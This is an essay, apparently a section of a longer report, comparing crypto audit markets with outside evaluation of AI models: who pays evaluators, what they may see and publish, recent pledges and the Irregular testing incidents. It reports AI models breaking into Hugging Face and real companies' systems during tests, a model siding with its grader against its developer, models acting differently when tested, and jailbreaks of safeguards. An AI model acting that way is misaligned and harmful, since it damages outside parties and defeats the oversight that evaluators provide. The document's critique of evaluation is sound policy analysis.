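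Accountants have faced the same question. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender had relied on an accounting firm's certificate for a company that turned out to be insolvent. New York's highest court held that the firm was not liable to the lender for ordinary carelessness, because it would otherwise face claims of unknown size from an unknown number of strangers, but that it could be liable for fraud. Some later courts have been more willing to hold accountants liable to outsiders they knew would rely on their work. A depositor could argue that an audit firm knows who will rely on its badge when it supplies one for a project's home page. The firm would answer that it had warned depositors in its disclaimer not to rely on the audit.

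Sherlock had promised cover in advance, so its payment for Euler did not depend on this argument. CertiK announced a fund for Merlin's users but denied responsibility. The Federal Trade Commission brought its case over Nomad against the bridge's operator, not its auditor.

Regulators mostly place duties on the companies that handle customers' money, not on auditors. The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), which has applied in full since 30 December 2024, requires exchanges, custodians and similar firms to hold a licence. Its preamble excludes services that are fully decentralised and have no intermediary, but many DeFi protocols have a team that can replace the code, so it is unclear how many qualify for this exclusion. A company that offers a token to the public must normally publish a white paper. The paper must give the outcome of any audit of the technology, but MiCA does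 not require an audit.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to EU financial firms since 17 January 2025, comes closer. Licensed crypto firms, except the smallest, must test the systems behind their critical functions at least once a year. The law lists source-code review among the possible tests, "where feasible". The testers must be independent, but they can be the firm's own staff. A firm that buys its technology remains responsible for complying, so it cannot defend itself to its regulator by saying that the faulty part was out of scope.

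In the United States, the GENIUS Act of July 2025 requires stablecoin issuers to have an accounting firm examine a monthly report on their reserves. The examination covers whether the money is there but not the code. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on crypto, said in March 2025 that the industry was "well past due" for audit standards of its own.

Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission went further with guidelines that took effect in June 2023. They direct licensed trading platforms to have an independent assessor check a token's smart contracts before listing it, unless the platforms can reasonably rely on an audit that someone else commissioned. A platform that accepts a worthless report risks its licence, so it has a reason to check the quality of the audit. The rule protects people who buy tokens on those platforms, but not those who deposit money directly in a DeFi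 protocol.

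## What the crypto audit market suggests for AI evaluation

AI developers also invite outside organisations, called evaluators, to examine their products, and then tell the public about it. Evaluators test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, or dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving users. Like a DeFi team, the developer usually chooses the evaluator and decides how much it can see. Years of public thefts have shown where that arrangement goes wrong in crypto, whereas AI evaluators got little public attention before the summer of 2026.

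### Who tests AI models and who pays

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, measures what models can do on their own and checks developers' claims about safety. In 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release, according to its own list of work. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, and according to its donation page it cannot accept gifts from employees of leading AI companies. Its money comes from donors, who committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. However, METR gets non-public access to models and subsidised use of them, and it has disclosed that these give it a reason to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

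Apollo Research, a company with a stated public purpose, looks for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer's intentions. Irregular, an Israeli start-up, runs simulated computer networks where developers can measure how well their models hack. It has about 35 employees and raised $80 million in 2025 at a $450 million valuation, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*.

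The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body, so it doesn't depend on fees from the developers whose models it tests. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes AISI's researchers as working away from the conflicts of interest they would face in industry. But AISI still needs developers' consent, because it tests their models under voluntary agreements like the one described in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

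Other evaluators have chosen different funding arrangements. AVERI, an institute led by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, refuses cash from leading AI companies but accepts credits for using their models, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, says in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges developers to avoid subsidising private companies. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, does the evaluation work. Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

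| Evaluator | Kind of organisation | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | Donors, plus subsidised use of models |
| Apollo Research | Company with a public purpose | Varies; OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors |
| Irregular | Start-up | Investors and, presumably, the developers it serves |
| UK AISI | Government body | Taxpayers |
| AVERI | Research institute | No cash from leading developers, but credits for using their models |
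| Faculty | Part of a consulting firm | Anthropic, for its work there |

### What evaluators may see and publish

*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the company's usual terms for outside assessors. OpenAI offers to pay all of them, though some decline, and payment never depends on the result. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish to protect confidential information and check the facts. The contract excerpts that OpenAI released treat anything an assessor discovers by using an unreleased model as confidential, so an assessor who finds a danger before launch needs OpenAI's written permission to tell the public.

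AI companies can give evaluators looser terms. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). The companies approved which non-public evidence could appear in the report but had no editorial control, according to the summary in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

AI evaluators often have little time to test a model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, disclosed that it got four business days with GPT-6 Astra before release, though OpenAI had agreed to five. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators cited by NPR, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

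Most people hear about these tests, if at all, through a system card, a report that a developer publishes with a new model. OpenAI summarizes outside tests in its cards and lets some assessors publish their own longer reports. According to NPR, the cards can give very little detail on how the evaluators reached their results.

### The pledges of September 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI let researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigate. MINT Research reports that the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* says that a planned two days at OpenAI grew to six over three visits, and that the researchers received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps.

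Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged in September to embed outside evaluators in his company, with access like an employee's and the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised the same kind of access. On 29 September the heads of six companies, including Google and Meta, signed a one-page accord at the White House. Among other voluntary steps, they agreed to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, but the accord does not specify how the reviews should work.

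Anthropic came closer to keeping its promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the access its own risk assessors have. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Other evaluators get less access, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as SecureBio, investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish.

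OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length:

- Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, to assess whether models could work against their developers without being detected.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the assessment METR had proposed.
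- Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI approves the members of the research teams in many cases. OpenAI did not have to let in four capable outside groups, and their reports could be valuable, but the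 terms do not amount to employee-like access.

### The tested party pays

Anthropic pays Faculty's fee, just as a crypto auditor's client pays for its audit. This looks odd given Anthropic's reported conditions for evaluators. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* says evaluators should not hold a developer's shares or receive its funding. More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter setting out minimum conditions for evaluators, including independent control of their findings. The letter also says embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess, a test Accenture would appear to fail.

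Unlike crypto auditors paid by their clients, METR, AVERI and the UK AISI take no fees from developers. The evidence that refusing fees helps is encouraging but thin. After reviewing part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR found weaknesses in a staff survey and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had appeared later. Few crypto auditors publish anything so critical of a client's reasoning, but one review cannot show that a paid evaluator would have been less critical.

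An unpaid evaluator still depends on developers for access, and a developer that dislikes a report can keep the evaluator out next time. METR and Redwood praised the access they eventually got at OpenAI and stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. That admission is the best evidence that the problem seen in crypto audits can persist without a fee.

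### The public sees the test but not its scope

An audit badge doesn't show which files the auditor read, and the phrase "independent assessor" similarly hides large differences in what evaluators can examine. OpenAI announced its four assessors together, but Goodfire will work largely for OpenAI's own staff, while METR will set its own priorities within the agreed limits. Apollo has a presence in OpenAI's building, but it cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

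However, the AI evaluators disclose more about their limits than a crypto badge shows. Apollo says it will list the questions it could not assess, and if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that affects its conclusions. SecureBio disclosed that it had lost a day. When Anthropic planned changes to its February report, METR published one review of the original text and another of the expected revision, and told readers to prefer the first.

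Determined readers can therefore often learn the scope of an AI evaluation, as determined depositors often could with an audit. The weakness in both markets is the short version that everyone else sees. Someone who learns that SecureBio tested Astra will probably not learn that SecureBio had four days to do it.

### Failures are rare and blame is unclear

A theft from a smart contract is public at once, but outsiders may never find out that an AI evaluator missed a danger. Suppose an evaluator wrongly reports that a model gives little help with making a biological weapon. Nobody will notice the error unless someone uses the model for that purpose, investigators trace the help to the model, and the developer or the police make this public.

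Blame for a failure in an AI model's safeguards is no easier to assign than it was for Nomad, whose code changed after its auditors had begun work. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI says it fixed the problem and confirmed the fix with its own tests, but AISI could not properly verify the final version. If a criminal later got past those safeguards, OpenAI could say that AISI had tested the model, and AISI could answer that it had not properly verified the version on sale.

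An important difference from crypto is that testing whether an AI model can hack may lead it to attack someone, whereas reading a smart contract does not put depositors' money at risk. Several developers had models do this in 2026, and an outside evaluator was partly responsible.

### Standards and liability

Neither market has a licence for assessors or a binding common standard. Several groups of AI evaluators have voluntarily adopted AEF-1, which includes questions about working conditions and conflicts of interest. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, told NPR that "transparency is quite poor overall right now."

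Liability for a bad evaluation is also unsettled. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face attack, as evidence of a loss of control. As in the FTC's complaint over Nomad, the defendant is the company that ran the system, not one that reviewed it.

Lawmakers have moved faster on AI than they did on smart contracts. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, will require leading AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission an independent compliance audit every year from 1 January 2028 and publish a summary. The audits will cover whether a company has met its obligations, not what its models can do. The developer will presumably still choose the auditor, since it commissions the audit, and readers will still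 see mainly a summary. The law could therefore create a large market for AI audits without removing the incentives that weakened crypto audits.

Two California bills offered other designs. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. A certificate would then have been worth more to a careless developer than to a careful one, which is when a badge misleads. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with the state and let people report an auditor's misconduct. Legislators later amended both bills, so their original terms are more useful as ideas than as a guide to Californian law.

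### Where the comparison fails

Researchers could roughly estimate the effect of crypto audits because thefts are visible and have a dollar value. AI evaluation has no comparable record of losses. Even if it did, telling a careful evaluator from a careless one could take about 1,100 evaluations from each, as it would for crypto auditors, or 55 years at 20 evaluations a year. Counting disasters therefore cannot show which AI evaluators are good, and judges will have to look at the quality of the work itself.

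An evaluator has few AI developers to work for, so losing a client matters more to it than to a crypto auditor. An evaluator with four equal clients, each paying for one evaluation a quarter, would lose eight fees if a client left for two years, or 2.4 fees of profit at a 30% margin. If a client always leaves after a failure blamed on the evaluator, and extra care lowers the risk of such a failure by two percentage points, that care is worth 0.02 × 2.4, or about 5% of a fee. That is nearly four times the 1.3% for a crypto firm with 10 audits a quarter.

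But the same threat also discourages candour. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing a client worth 2.4 fees by 10 percentage points, softening it is worth 0.1 × 2.4, or 24% of a fee. On these assumptions, the evaluator gains five times as much by pleasing the client as by being careful. The numbers are invented, but the direction agrees with Frenkel's model of rating agencies. Because AI evaluation has a few repeat clients, its market is closer to that for mortgage-backed securities than to that for crypto audits.

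Evaluators have some bargaining power too, because few organisations can do the work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies can almost dictate terms. That is probably true while a developer can release a model without an outside test. As developers come under legal or political pressure to name an evaluator, a respected one should be able to demand more access, unless its rivals accept worse terms.

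Public bodies make a larger difference. Crypto has no equivalent of the UK AISI, which can publish an unwelcome result without losing revenue. A similar American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found two new flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. By combining these with another trick, its testers took control of the system in about half of their attempts. But public testers face pressures from government, and, as with GPT-5.5, they can run out of time or access.

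Models change after testing, as code does, but outsiders have more trouble tracking the changes. A blockchain shows anyone which program is running, whereas an AI developer can alter the filters, instructions and monitoring software around its model without outsiders noticing. Apollo argues that even testing the final model may come too late, because a tendency to scheme could appear midway through training and then become hidden. When Apollo tested a version of OpenAI's o3, a late stage of the model sided with the grader against its developer's wishes 87% of the time, compared with 40% at an earlier stage. Apollo therefore wants outsiders to examine the training as well.

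Models can also behave differently because they detect a test, according to evaluators interviewed by NPR. A smart contract does the same thing for an auditor as for a thief, but an AI model might not, so a clean test result for a model is weaker evidence than a clean run of a program, even if nothing has changed since.

### Irregular and its clients

The Irregular case is the closest thing to a test of whether AI developers punish an evaluator for a failure. Irregular ran hacking tests for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google in an environment that should have been closed to the internet but was not. Some of the models reached outside computers, and Claude models broke into the systems of three real companies. Irregular attributes all the incidents to one fault. In a statement on 4 August, OpenAI (2026) referred to incidents at two outside testing partners, so Irregular was not the only evaluator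 with a problem.

The public learned of this slowly. Anthropic noticed the problem first and disclosed it on 30 July, and OpenAI and Meta followed in early August. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, asked Irregular on 7 August whether other clients were affected, but a spokesperson would not go into details. According to Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Irregular had already told all four developers in late July, and Google did not disclose its case until September. So when Irregular declined to answer, the public did not know about another affected client. Confidentiality clauses may explain its silence, but people outside the four companies could not find out how far the problem had spread.

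No client is publicly known to have left Irregular. OpenAI and Anthropic said soon after the first disclosures that they were still working with it. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests, but Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* (2026) reports that it restarted them with new controls by the end of August. The article does not establish that Irregular regained its previous share of that work. Neither company has since named Irregular as an embedded evaluator, but those roles mostly concern model behavior and risks, so its absence is weak evidence of a penalty.

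In November its chief executive, Dan Lahav, was still defending the firm at a technology conference in London. He blamed human error and time pressure, and said the firm had fixed the fault the same day. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* notes that he has released few technical details, and that his 11,000-word post in August did not explain what went wrong.

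Clients have good reasons to stay with Irregular. Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor* cites Sundeep Bhimireddy, an AI executive at another start-up, as saying that few organisations can test models at this level. A developer that left would lose expertise it cannot easily replace, and the fault was simple to fix. The developers also share some of the blame. Experts quoted by Globes said monitoring could have caught the connection in time to stop the tests. A developer that denounced Irregular would prompt people to ask why its own staff had not noticed.

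The companies that the models broke into did not choose Irregular, much as depositors do not choose an auditor. They have the strongest reason to want a careful evaluator, but they have no contract to cancel. Any penalty for Irregular happened in private, perhaps through lower fees or tighter controls. Its accounts are private and its $450 million valuation predates the incidents, so a loss would not be visible in either. Four months is also a short time to judge by. The case is consistent with the brief penalty that Landsman and colleagues found in crypto, but one firm's experience cannot confirm that finding.

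### Lessons, from the best supported to the least

Developers should state the scope and version tested beside any claim of testing. This recommendation has the strongest evidence because it doesn't depend on a disputed estimate. The Nomad and Euler thefts show the danger of leaving those details out, and AISI could not verify GPT-5.5's final configuration. A system card that names an evaluator should give, in the same paragraph, the version tested, the number of days, whether the safeguards were on, what the evaluator asked for and did not get, and who approved the text. Developers already know all of this, so publishing it would take almost no effort. It would also protect careful evaluators, because a developer could no longer use an evaluator's name to vouch for work the evaluator had not done.

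Technical checks could eventually support such statements. In a pilot in the summer of 2026, AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a part of a computer that keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner. Both sides approved the code in advance. The encrypted test questions and the model went into the enclave, so Google never saw the questions and AVERI never saw the model's inner workings. The hardware produced a signed record of which code ran, which resembles CertiK's check that live code matches the audited version. Keeping the questions hidden stops a developer from training a model on them.

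The pilot had gaps. AVERI could not inspect all the code, and Google's own services helped sign the record. The pilot released no safety score, so the public learned that the method worked but not how the model scored. A developer would also have to show that the model in the enclave was the one it sells.

AI evaluation should have a public record of each evaluator's failures. In crypto, lists of thefts made it possible to study auditors, but they could not be used to rank the firms because they left out each firm's successful work. A register for AI should list every evaluation and its scope, and add failures as they come to light. It could also set a common deadline for reporting incidents that affect several developers, so that one does not disclose seven weeks after another, as Google did after Anthropic.

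A register might deter evaluators from taking difficult work or developers from admitting incidents. METR and Redwood worry about deterring developers, which is a reason to take this risk seriously. Entries should distinguish between a missed danger, a mistake in running the test and a limit that the developer imposed, because clients and the public should react differently to each. METR has set a good example by publishing an account of its own two security incidents in 2026, including one in which attackers stole a key to public models.

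AI developers could pay evaluators for findings. The support for this suggestion is weaker, since the statistical evidence that bug bounties reduce theft is unreliable, although some bounties have clearly led to repairs of dangerous flaws. Jailbreaks would suit a bounty because they either work or don't, and the developer can check them in minutes. Scheming is harder, because people can disagree about what a model's behaviour means, and a reward for alarming results would encourage alarming interpretations. Nobody can claim a bounty for showing that a model is safe. OpenAI's rule that payment never depends on the result is sensible for an overall verdict, and a developer could keep it for verdicts while paying extra for each verified flaw. An evaluator that lost four days of testing to a launch date would still need a guaranteed fee for routine work.

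AI companies that pay for evaluations should not choose the evaluators. Crypto offers almost no direct evidence for this, because even the Uniswap fund lets each team choose its auditor from a list. The case rests mostly on theory and on experience with credit ratings and accounting. Brundage has suggested a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select". Tech Policy Press published a plan for a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which was roughly $10 million to $50 million a year for the largest companies when the plan was published. One such contribution would be comparable to the $71 million that METR raised from donors in half a year.

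The fund would remove a developer's power to hire a lenient evaluator, but not its power to restrict access, so it would also need rules on access. Evaluators could start trying to please whoever ran the fund. Illinois could test the idea cheaply before 2028 by assigning auditors to some developers and letting others choose their own. With so few developers, the test would have to compare the audits rather than count accidents. This proposal has the least evidence behind it of the four, but it is the only one that addresses developers' choice of their own evaluators.
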